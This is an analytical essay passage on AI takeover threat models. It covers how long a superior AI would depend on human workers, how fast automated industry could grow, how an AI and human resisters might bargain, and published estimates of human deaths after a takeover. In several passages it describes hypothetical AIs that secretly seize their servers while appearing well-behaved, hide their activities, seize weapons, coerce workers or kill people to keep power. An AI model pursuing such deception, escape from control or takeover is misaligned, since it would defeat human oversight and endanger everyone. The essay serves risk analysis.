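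Human approval also slows these systems, and requiring it is partly a choice. Anthropic's Claude model lets officers query Maven in ordinary language, and the Pentagon fell out with the company after it demanded that nobody use the model for fully automated strikes. Ukraine has already removed the human from the last stage of some attacks. Arquilla describes how an operator guides several drones toward the enemy and identifies targets, and software then takes over for the strike, or whenever Russian jamming cuts the radio link.

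Egel, Robinson and colleagues (2019) predicted in *AI and Irregular Warfare* that AI would not revolutionise irregular warfare within a decade, mainly because it was hard to expand the supply of analysts who could interpret the data, and because the data would often be scarce, corrupted or deliberately misleading. Seven years later, the forecast looks reasonable for human armies. A superior AI would not face the shortage of analysts, though, since it could run as many copies of itself as its computers allowed.

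Bad data would still be a problem for a superior AI. In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) recall that the United States scattered sensors through the jungles of Laos during the Vietnam War to find North Vietnamese supplies, but the enemy easily fooled the sensors. They also argue that targeting software represents what an enemy does but not why it fights. This omission matters to a state trying to end a war by agreement, but far less to an AI trying only to locate people.

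The aims in these wars were also political. Washington wanted concessions from Tehran, and Israel wanted its hostages back and Hamas disarmed. Both needed their opponents to comply, and Sullivan found that strong states often fail at such aims. In November 2026, according to JNS's *Israel* (2026), the Israeli prime minister's office complained that Hamas had not given up a single weapon. An AI that did not need its opponents' agreement would not face this problem.

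For these reasons, the performance of today's systems is better treated as a minimum for what a superior AI could do than as an estimate of it. Seeing through rock and soil should remain difficult, because the limit is physical rather than human. But the people in the tunnels depended on supplies from above, which an AI could cut off permanently. Most of Gaza's food came from outside during the war. There was often far too little of it, and Israel let none in for about eleven weeks in the spring of 2025. In October 2026, with trucks running again, merchants reported that Hamas was demanding about $3,200 for each one.

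## Scenario analyses of how long an AI would depend on people

A superior AI might at first depend on people, much as fighters in Gaza depended on food that their enemy could keep out. People run the power stations, mines and chip factories that keep today's computers working. If the AI still needed them after a takeover, they could refuse to work or damage the machines in their care. How long they kept this leverage would depend on when the AI became self-sufficient.

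Cotra (2026) proposes a demanding test of self-sufficiency in *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, imagines that every human suddenly dies. A population of AIs is self-sufficient if it could then keep making copies of itself indefinitely. It would have to repair its own power supply, mine quartz, turn the quartz into chips, and house and power the new chips. Cotra thinks AIs might pass this test within five years and probably will within ten. But she adds that AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while they still depended on people for important physical work.

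Informed people disagree widely about when AI could stop needing humans, as Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* shows. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written for years about self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance that AI becomes self-sufficient within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

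### How many people the AI would need

An AI's need for people would probably shrink gradually. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them, but she knows of no detailed map of the supply chain that would confirm this. She wants somebody to track the number as it falls.

Even if the AI needed 40 million workers, that would be only one person in 200. More than 99 percent of people could refuse to help and the AI could still fill every job, provided the rest had the right skills and lived in the right places. The real requirement may be higher, because those workers would need farmers and doctors of their own. Still, to leave the AI short of workers, refusal would have to be nearly universal or come from people who were hard to replace. If only 2 percent of people refused, roughly the share of active resisters in occupied France, the AI could easily replace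 them unless they held unusual jobs.

Lee's best arguments concern people of this kind. He expects machines to do 99 percent of many jobs and a person to do the rest, such as climbing a telephone pole to replace a cable. These jobs are scattered around the world, so an AI that needed something from a mine in Chile would need a person there. He also imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing while the machines and textbooks remain. The rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers knew was never written down.

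Cotra replies that companies have good financial reasons to train AIs to do this work long before any takeover. She expects that within a year or two, demand for AI chips will exceed what TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, can produce. She also thinks a capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

Specialists could lose their leverage before robots replace them. Lee thinks that perhaps a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply, an AI could run a whole society by giving people cameras and earpieces and telling them exactly what to do. If the AI supplied the expertise, it could replace a striking engineer with anyone willing to follow instructions, and the camera would make it hard for the replacement to sabotage the work unnoticed. Lee hopes people would not put up with this.

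Near the end of its dependence on people, the AI might need only a few thousand or a few hundred of them. Cotra points out that a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors would then be enough, even if everyone else refused.

### Reasons to expect long dependence

The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would probably doom itself too. The group was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. Power stations need staff and spare parts. AI chips last only about five to seven years, and making new ones depends on a few specialised firms in different parts of the world.

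According to the essay, people would probably notice if an AI first tested whether it could do all this alone, because manufacturing chips or maintaining its own power grid is easier to detect than lying about its aims. The AI could instead try to enslave or persuade the skilled workers, but it would need the cooperation of a large and widely scattered group.

This is a good argument against killing people early, but it matters less after a takeover, because the AI would no longer have to hide its experiments. It could keep the workers alive, learn their jobs openly, and dismiss them when it was ready. One reader objected that the essay overlooks partial solutions an AI would look for if it had these problems. For example, it could ration its computing to make the existing chips last.

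Some refusals would also take much longer than others to have an effect. If the AI's chips lasted six years and were evenly spread in age, half of them would still be working three years after the last chip factory closed. A data centre that lost electricity would stop as soon as its backup supply ran out. The people who run power stations would therefore have the most immediate leverage.

Power workers who stopped work to resist an AI would also harm many other people. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs to function worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. Writing about how governments might contain an AI, he warns that an emergency shutdown of power and production would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He also thinks an AI could survive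 locally with only some of the five. An AI with a few well-supplied data centres might therefore outlast the cities around them, and neighbours would press the power workers to go back to work.

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) begins its argument with military equipment. Jake Steckler once commanded an American army company with about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The American military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate and guard most of its equipment, which they keep disconnected from the internet. Even the "AI-enabled" drones now in service mostly have human pilots, and people have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

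Steckler doubts that this will change quickly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the country's nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. His earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks that slow the adoption of AI. He thinks an AI could overcome any one obstacle to a takeover, but would have to overcome so many that the worst outcomes are improbable.

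Multiplying the obstacles together makes sense only if the AI has to get past all of them. Steckler himself describes how the AI could gain military power by seizing existing weapons, building its own, or getting leaders to order their forces to stand down. His evidence about crewed helicopters counts heavily against seizing existing weapons but has little bearing on the other two routes.

Assuming a takeover, his description also offers a little hope that resistance would last, because weapons that an AI can't switch off remotely would stay usable after governments fell if their crews kept them.

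Physical bottlenecks would slow the AI's own industry too. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, however clever the machines. He accuses writers on AI risk of treating the world like a chessboard, on which the cleverer player always finds a way to win. His main target is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI's factories and solar panels have spread so far by 2030 that people are in the way. He is surely right that intelligence doesn't remove the need to move steel and concrete. How long that takes depends on how fast machines can make more machines, which economists can at least try to measure.

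### Reasons to expect short dependence

Two older arguments for a quick end to dependence are now mainly of historical interest. In the first, a 2022 Cold Takes essay, Holden Karnofsky supposed that somebody would build an AI in about 2036 that could do more or less any intellectual work a person can do from a computer. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, the developer could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could defeat people without being more intelligent than them, because they could earn money, buy more computers and end up with more workers and resources.

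Karnofsky accepted that people could switch off the servers. The AIs would therefore need an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and factories safely, perhaps on land that human allies had bought or rented. They would depend heavily on people at first, and would have to end that dependence while either hiding their activities or deterring an attack.

AI has since moved faster than Karnofsky assumed in his example. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that by August 2026 researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, although he had failed to automate his own job. Karnofsky based his numbers on an earlier report by Cotra and chose 2036 as a fairly early date for an AI that could only work from a computer. Cotra now thinks that by 2036 AIs will probably be able to run the entire physical supply chain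 too.

Carl Shulman argued in 2023 that an AI's dependence on people might end before anyone knew there was a conflict. In the case he described to Patel, AIs have secretly gained control of the servers they run on but keep behaving well. People continue building chip factories, robots and automated weapons, partly because each country fears falling behind its rivals. The takeover could then consist of a largely automated army disobeying an order. People would already have built the AI's industry for it and would have no leverage over it afterwards.

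#### Industrial seeds

Shulman also imagined an industrial "seed", an isolated facility with enough equipment to make the tools that make other tools. If a seed produced parts faster than they wore out, it could eventually rebuild industry after a war had destroyed the rest. The main limit, he said, is size. With current technology a seed would have to be very large, because chip factories alone have huge supply chains. A compact seed would need technology the AI had yet to develop. He mentioned engineered organisms as one possibility, since living things copy themselves quickly without factories.

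Jack Clark's newsletter described a plan for industry on the Moon that suggests the order in which a seed might grow. The first generation of machines makes gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells, but the machines can't make all their own electronics until the sixth generation. The planners thought the whole process would take "just a few decades". An AI on Earth might be much faster because it could use scrap, roads and surviving factories, but chips would probably still be among the last things it learned to make alone.

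Some people think an AI could restart from even less, such as a solar-powered chip and a remote-controlled robot that scavenged for parts. But today's robots and solar equipment rely on the same long supply chains and might fail within weeks or months without spare parts.

#### How fast machines could multiply

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, gives the most detailed estimate of growth. He uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with tables of the buildings and equipment each industry owns. He replaces human workers with robots and chips, which the economy can produce like any other goods. He then assumes that the economy reinvests its output in more machines, and calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together.

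An economy that didn't need human workers would double in size about once a year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because there would be nobody to staff a second set of factories. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, reached a similar figure in 2025. It described three phases of what it calls the industrial explosion. In the first, AI-directed human labour might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the second, robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. In the third, microscopic machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, also discusses the case for weekly doubling and the limits natural resources would impose.

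| Estimate | Doubling time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Binder, full automation | About 1 year | AI does all the cognitive work, robots do the physical work, and the economy reinvests as much as it can |
| Binder, allowing for construction delays | Well under 2 years | The same, but buildings take time to finish |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | 20 months | The other half goes to people |
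| Binder, without fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 | Solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs |
| Binder, first build-out | Several years for total output | A start from today's economy, with few robots |
| Forethought, robot factories | About 1 year | Existing physical technology and full automation of cognitive work |
| Forethought, microscopic machines | Days or weeks | Technology that nobody has built |

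The first build-out matters most for people's leverage. Binder estimates that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while annual robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Cotra puts current production of humanoid robots at thousands or tens of thousands a year. Going from 10,000 a year to 10 million takes ten doublings, so factories would at first have to double output much faster than once a year. Binder thinks they could, because investors would outbid other industries for machinery and workers.

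Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first fully capable humanoid and 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones. Six years ago he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. His main worry about humanoids is that they break down, and one whose elbow motor fails after a week can't replace a human body that can work for decades.

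Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the growth rate, because they are such a small part of total output. A robot that lasted a tenth as long would have roughly the same effect as one that cost ten times as much, so on his figures frequent breakdowns would not slow growth much either. If machines could do all the repairs, the AI could use unreliable robots and make more of them.

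Binder also responds to Lee's point about the last few tasks that need people. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This would also weaken strikers, since the AI could replace them with unemployed people.

The calculation's weak point is that input-output tables record what a chip factory buys but not what its engineers know, so they can't show whether an AI could run the factory after the engineers left. The tables also describe an intact economy at peace, whereas an AI that had just fought a war might start with a damaged one. The figures for later technology have even less support. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that almost nobody tries to estimate how long a capable AI would take to develop particular physical technologies.

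If Binder is roughly right, resisters would have to act during the build-out. In the earlier growth model, a million resisters doing $100 billion of damage a year delayed a $10 trillion industrial base by about eight days when it doubled every year. If the base took four years to double, as electricity generation might at first, the same damage would delay it by about four months. The delay is about 16 times as long because the damage cancels four times as large a share of each year's growth, and the base takes four times as long to make up each loss.

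### Whether governments would fall first

People would keep their leverage after the fall of governments only if the governments fell before the AI became self-sufficient. Shulman suggested that an AI might act that early if it expected a newer AI to replace it, was competing with other AIs over the timing, or feared discovery. But he thought an AI would be most vulnerable in this period because the large server farms it relied on would be easy to identify, so he expected an early takeover to begin in secret if possible.

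If Steckler's and Kaveh's obstacles make it very hard to defeat armies without a large robot industry, the AIs that succeed will mostly be ones that already have such an industry. The obstacles would make a takeover less likely, but after a successful one, people who hoped to resist would be more likely to have nothing the AI needed.

There might be no war if one side outgrew the others. Binder notes that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times as much production. That ratio stays the same as long as both sides grow at the same steady rate. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether a leading country could outgrow the entire world, which becomes easier if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. A leader with a two-year head start would be about five times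 as large as its rival when the rival started growing, and about 27 times as large less than two years later. If an AI secretly controlled the leading country's industry, the other governments could still be functioning when they lost any chance of stopping it.

An AI that still needed people would also have a reason to prevent state collapse. Governments already pay power workers, police the roads and get food to the cities, so an AI with little administration of its own would find a government that had surrendered more useful than one that had collapsed. Complete collapse therefore seems most likely after the AI has become self-sufficient, or if a war gets out of control and destroys things the AI wanted to keep.

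If governments collapsed early, the AI would badly need labour. Binder expects that the first years of a build-out might draw more people into factories, because there would be too few robots to build the robots that investors wanted. An AI rebuilding after a war would face the same shortage. It might depend on people for several years on Binder's figures, or for decades if Lee is right. Armed bands in the hills could worsen the shortage by attacking equipment that only people could repair.

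### What people could bargain for

An AI that people can hurt has a reason to offer them something. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard theory from political science in which two sides divide a pot of resources. They can fight for the whole pot, but fighting destroys some of it, so there is always some division that both would prefer to war.

To put this in symbols, let the pot be worth 1, let p be the AI's chance of winning a war outright, and let c be what the war would cost it. The AI can expect p − c from fighting, so it should accept any deal that leaves it at least that much. The most it would concede to people is

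1 − p + c

Suppose that before the AI is self-sufficient, it has a 95 percent chance of winning a fight but would lose 10 percent of what is at stake to strikes and sabotage. It would then give up as much as 15 percent to avoid the fight. If its chance of winning later rises to 99.9 percent and the loss falls to 0.1 percent, it would concede at most 0.2 percent, which as a share of the world's land is an area about the size of Italy. These are upper limits, and people with a lot to lose from a war might settle for much less.

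The bargaining theory stops being useful when one side is vastly stronger. Goldstein restricts it to AIs with roughly human-level power, because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap widens. The AI in this scenario has already defeated human armies, so the theory applies only while the AI depends on people for something else.

Changes in power make a deal difficult even then. In the example, both sides can see that the AI will soon be able to win with almost no losses, and will then have no reason to keep a promise of 15 percent. People might therefore strike or fight while they still could. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, but nobody could enforce a cap after a takeover.

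He also expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, since AI capabilities are hard to measure. Power workers thinking about a strike would not know whether the AI could already replace them, and the AI would have good reason to claim that it could. They might give in when a strike would have worked, or strike after the AI could do without them. Restraint would also be harder to agree on, because human enemies can promise to spare each other's cities and civilians, while an AI may have no cities or civilians to spare.

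People could trust an AI's offer more easily if it delivered its side of the deal first. Shulman suggested that an AI might hand over technology with benefits that people could check immediately. Medicines, seeds or tools that worked without the AI's help would stay useful even if it later broke its word. A scattered population could accept these locally, without a common leader to agree on everyone's behalf.

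Shulman thought the AI might demand that people not interfere while it built robots and infrastructure that could survive without people. Workers who agreed would have to get what they wanted before the robots were finished.

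## Estimates of whether people would survive, and whether survivors could still resist

Once an AI can sustain itself without human workers, people survive only if it can't kill them all or chooses not to. A few researchers and forecasters have estimated how likely survival is, though according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Their reasons are more useful than their numbers, because survivors' chances of resisting would depend heavily on why they survived.

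### How many people might die

The most detailed estimate comes from *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He assumes that AIs acting against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. He guesses that about 50 percent of people now alive would die, and that there is about a 25 percent chance of extinction within 300 years. The 50 percent is an average over outcomes ranging from few deaths to everyone dying. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

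| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider harm |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, about 30% of people dead on average |
| The takeover itself, including keeping power afterwards | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people dead on average |
| An active wish to harm people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The three chances of extinction add up to roughly 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, Greenblatt thinks about 35 percent of people would die on average, which brings the expected death toll to about half of all people.

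Industrial expansion is the largest cause of extinction in his estimate. An AI that didn't care about people might kill them by overheating the planet or destroying the plants and animals they live on, or because they were slightly in its way. But he thinks sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue. It would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space, so even a very slight wish to keep people alive could be enough.

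A month's delay would matter more to an AI in a hurry. If its industry doubled every year, being a month behind would leave it with about 6 percent less industry at any given date, which could be serious in a race against a rival AI. Greenblatt lists such races, impatience and error as reasons why an AI's slight wish to keep people alive might not save anyone.

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the AI would have at least this slight wish to spare people. It might have picked up some concern for them in training, or it might expect other powerful beings, such as aliens it met later, to reward it for sparing humans. His estimate of whether people would survive depends heavily on this 85 percent guess. One reader who found the argument reasonable could not put the chance above 10 to 15 percent. If that reader is right, extinction is very likely, since Greenblatt agrees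 that an all-powerful AI with no reason to spare people would end up killing them all.

Slight kindness in the AI is less likely to prevent deaths from the takeover itself, because killing people might help the AI win or stay in power. Greenblatt thinks the takeover could kill most people or almost nobody, and he expects more deaths if the AI is weaker. He thinks the AI is unlikely to be actively hostile to people, but it could be if training left it with strange preferences about them, since they feature prominently in its training data.

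### Whether an AI could kill everyone

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND tested the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to wipe out, but could not fully confirm it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer writes that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. Even a war using every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. If a disaster killed 99.99 percent of people, more than 800,000 would still be alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

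The RAND team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the necessary physical systems, got people to help while hiding its actions, and could keep operating without people. The last condition is necessary because the AI would still have to deal with the survivors after society began to collapse.

These requirements are much less reassuring after a takeover, because a superior AI would already control the physical systems and would have little need to hide. If it was also self-sufficient, the only remaining requirement would be the aim.

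The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about such dangers, made a similar objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that conquerors rarely need to kill many people to gain control. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that had gained control could then take any amount of time to cause extinction. The example leaves out soldiers killed in the fighting, and some Dutch people later resisted the occupation. But it supports the main point that most people could survive a takeover and still have no protection afterwards.

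#### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about shorter-term events. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports these median forecasts:

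| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2100, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The last two rows come from a later survey that only some participants answered. None of the forecasts is conditional on a takeover, so they can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's. Someone could give a low figure because they thought people would survive a takeover or because they thought one would never happen. Dividing the second row by the first gives 18 percent for the superforecasters and 25 percent for the AI experts. These ratios are only a rough indication of how likely each group thought it was that a catastrophe caused by AI would end in extinction.

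For the tournament's main forecasts, extinction meant a world population below 5,000, and many participants thought this threshold extremely hard to reach. They pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in isolated tribes. Finding such people one small group at a time would take an AI great effort, even though they posed no threat to it. One team compared them to raccoons, which nobody would expect an AI to exterminate.

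This is a good reason to doubt that a war or a plague would kill everyone, but it is weaker against an opponent that can keep searching for survivors. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that participants may have ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction because it could hunt survivors down.

Participants also underestimated how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compared forecasts with results on four tests of AI. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. But accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to people's views of the long-term risks, so this error doesn't show whose extinction forecasts are better.

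In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of discussion, which did little to settle their disagreement. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group ended with a median forecast of a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12 percent. One of their main disagreements was whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI.

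#### Industrial growth as a cause of extinction

AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that living somewhere remote would not protect people, because the AI's industry could kill them without the AI having to find them. A nuclear explosion has a limited blast radius and antibodies can stop a plague, but industrial growth stops only at physical limits, such as the amount of matter and energy in the solar system. Long before reaching those limits, the AI might cover the land with machines, heat the planet with them or block the sunlight.

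Living somewhere remote could stop protecting people if the AI's industry heated the whole planet. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use on Earth kept doubling, it would match the absorbed sunlight after 12 to 13 doublings. That would take roughly 12 to 13 years if it doubled every year, or about 250 years if it doubled every 20 years. If the energy came from nuclear power or from space, the heat would make the planet uninhabitable well before then. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, and the AI might move its industry into space.

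The reply is convincing for an AI that wants to grow without limit and cares nothing for people. AISafety.info accepts that people might survive if the AI cared about them even a little. An AI with modest aims might also stop growing before the planet became uninhabitable.

### Soares and Christiano on the AI's reasons to kill

The best-known dispute about whether people would survive began with Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. He argued that an AI truly indifferent to people would kill them all for two independent reasons.

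Soares's first reason is that living things contain a lot of usable energy and the sun has far more, and the AI would have no reason to take only one. If it collected all the sun's energy, the Earth would freeze. His second reason is that people who had built one superintelligence might build another. He thought it would be easier for the AI to kill them than to design everything it owned to withstand a future rival.

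Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a takeover might well kill billions of people, but he put the probability closer to 50 percent than to 99 percent. He estimated that killing everyone would gain the AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, mostly by saving it about a month. Even a tiny preference for or against people would therefore determine whether it killed them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and on many other things they care about only slightly.

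Soares and Christiano disagree less than it first appears. Soares was describing an AI with no concern for people, and he thought it moderately likely that a real one would care slightly about something resembling humans. But he expected an AI that cared in this way to replace people with something that suited it better. Christiano thought there were many ways for an AI to end up caring a little about the civilization that made it. Neither has direct evidence, since nobody has observed the preferences of a superior AI.

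In the discussion of Soares's essay, Greenblatt first put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about one in three. He later lowered his estimates, and by 2025 he put it at 25 percent. Changes of this size are natural on such a speculative question, so the difference between 25 and 35 percent shouldn't carry much weight.

For resisters, the more important disagreement is about whether people would be dangerous to the AI. Soares thought that watching people closely enough to stop them from building a rival AI would be harder than killing them. One commenter answered that several AI police for every living person would need only a tiny share of the AI's resources. Both could be right, because watching people might take more resources than killing them and still use only a tiny share of what the AI has. But in the commenter's scenario, survivors would have little room to resist because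 they would be under constant guard.

Christiano also expected that a powerful AI could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using less than a trillionth of its resources. He was more worried about weak AIs, which might have trouble neutralising people without killing them, and about AIs at war with one another.

### Threatening resisters and harmless ones

If these arguments are right, resisters face a dilemma. If they can seriously harm the AI, they give it a reason to kill them. Greenblatt points out that an AI without total dominance might improve its chances of staying in power by exterminating most people. If resisters can't harm the AI, it may leave them alone, but they can't stop the expansion that will eventually take their land or water or ruin their climate.

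Resisters are in the most danger when they have the most leverage. A weak AI is easier to hurt, so it has more to gain from killing people who might hurt it. It also needs human labour, which protects workers, and Greenblatt thinks killing fewer people might help it keep human allies. Neither of these reasons for restraint protects armed bands in the hills. If the AI grows strong enough to ignore them, they become safer from attack but lose most of their chance to change anything.

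*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which machines gradually take over the economy and landowners convert farmland to solar panels because food is less profitable. Some people protest violently, and the machines kill them "as pests". Most of the others starve within a few years, although nobody sets out to kill humanity. The story illustrates how a peaceful majority could die soon after the rebels, but it provides no evidence about how likely this is.

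People who pose no threat at first might also become one later. One reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that people would fight desperately once they saw the planet becoming uninhabitable, and that the AI would then exterminate them to remove the threat. He therefore expected a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. If he is right, the AI could avoid this fight only by winning people's acceptance, confining them or expanding somewhere else.

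### Whether resisters could win concessions

The AI might make a concession if resisters did enough damage to make one worthwhile but not enough to make killing them the better option. Suppose it could leave a mountain region alone in return for fewer attacks. Let D be the total damage the resisters would do if the AI did nothing, C what the AI would lose by making the concession, and K what it would lose by killing the resisters, including any value it places on their lives. Let r be the share of D that would continue after the concession because some groups refused to stop.

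Doing nothing costs the AI D, killing the resisters costs it K, and conceding costs it C + rD. Conceding is the cheapest option when

C/(1 − r) < D < (K − C)/r

At least one level of damage meets both conditions only if C < (1 − r)K.

For example, suppose K is 100 and C is 10. If half the attacks would continue after a concession, conceding is the AI's best option only when the resisters do between 20 and 180 units of damage. Below 20, the AI is better off tolerating them, and above 180, it is better off killing them. If 90 percent of the attacks would continue, no level of damage makes conceding better than both alternatives.

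This is bad for decentralized resistance, which has no leaders who could promise, as the Boers' leaders did, that all the groups would stop. An AI could still make separate deals with individual valleys whose residents controlled the local fighters. But a concession to one group might encourage others to attack, which would make concessions less worthwhile for the AI.

The range would probably narrow as the AI grew. Better machines would make resisters easier to find, lowering K, and the land the resisters wanted would become more valuable to the AI as it ran out of other places to build, raising C. D could also be very large if survivors might build a rival AI, as Soares worries, because even a small chance of losing everything might matter more to the AI than years of sabotage. Survivors without chip factories would have little chance of building one, but those with leftover computers might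 look more dangerous.

If the AI had a stronger wish to spare people, K would rise and the range would widen. Greenblatt thinks a slight wish would probably not prevent many deaths when killing helped the AI gain or keep power, but that it could if sparing people were one of the AI's main aims. An AI that cared that much might spare people whether or not they fought, so resisters could easily credit their fighting for a concession the AI would have made anyway.

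Some people doubt that a stable middle exists. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal survey on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, asked about mass deaths if general AI is built. The median estimate was 15 percent, but only 12 people answered, so it is weak evidence of wider opinion. One commenter argued that people who are powerless, worthless to those in power and in their way end up dead. The survey's author replied that humans have wiped out close competitors but spare many other species that are minor obstacles. That is a fair reply about harmless people, but resisters who did enough damage to win concessions would no longer be a minor obstacle.

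### Survivors who could not resist

Most of the people who survive in Greenblatt's and Christiano's scenarios do so because the AI keeps them alive or lets them live. Some might live normally on a planet it had preserved. Others might live in shelters where it supplied their food and air, which would leave them fewer chances to resist than people in almost any occupied country. An estimate of how many people survive is therefore an upper limit on how many could resist, and the true number might be far lower.

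The RAND team and the forecasters were mainly thinking of people the AI would find hard to reach. These people would be freer, but they would also be far from the AI's factories and power lines. Millions of them could live in deserts, forests and mountains, much as the hill peoples of Zomia did, without slowing the AI's growth. AISafety.info adds that remote survivors would pose no threat unless they started rebuilding civilization. The AI might therefore target them for building the farms, workshops and schools that could eventually strengthen them.

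Whether resistance persists also depends on how many people die. At a rate of one resister per ten thousand people, there would be 800,000 resisters if everyone survived, but only 80 if 99.99 percent of people died. At the 2 percent rate that Paxton estimated for occupied France, the same survivors would include 16,000 resisters, but they would be scattered across the planet, and many would be too busy looking for food to resist.

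Resistance could last a long time even if people eventually went extinct. Greenblatt's estimate includes any extinction that the takeover causes within 300 years, so in some of those cases people could live freely for ten generations before the AI's industry reached them.
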